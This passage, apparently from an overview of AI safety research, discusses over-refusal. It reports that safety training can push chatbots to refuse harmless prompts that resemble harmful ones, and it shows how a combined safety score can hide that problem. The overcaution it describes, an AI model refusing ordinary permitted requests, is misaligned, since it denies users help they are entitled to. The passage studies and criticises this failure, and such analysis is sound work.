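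### Refusing too much

A chatbot that refuses every request does no harm but is no use. *Rethinking GRPO* describes how safety training can push a model towards refusing too much, because what it learns from harmful prompts spreads to harmless ones that look similar. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move towards answers that explain a refusal or offer a safer alternative. Its own method still refuses harmful requests but is designed to make the refusals more constructive. This helps when a model should refuse, but the model still fails the user if it refuses a harmless question, however politely.

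Developers need to measure needless refusals separately from harmful answers. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports the rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks and the rate of refusals on a fourth made up of harmless prompts, but it also averages all four into one safety score, where lower is better. A model that refused everything would score 25 percent, the same as a model that gave harmful answers to a quarter of the harmful prompts and refused a quarter of the harmless ones.
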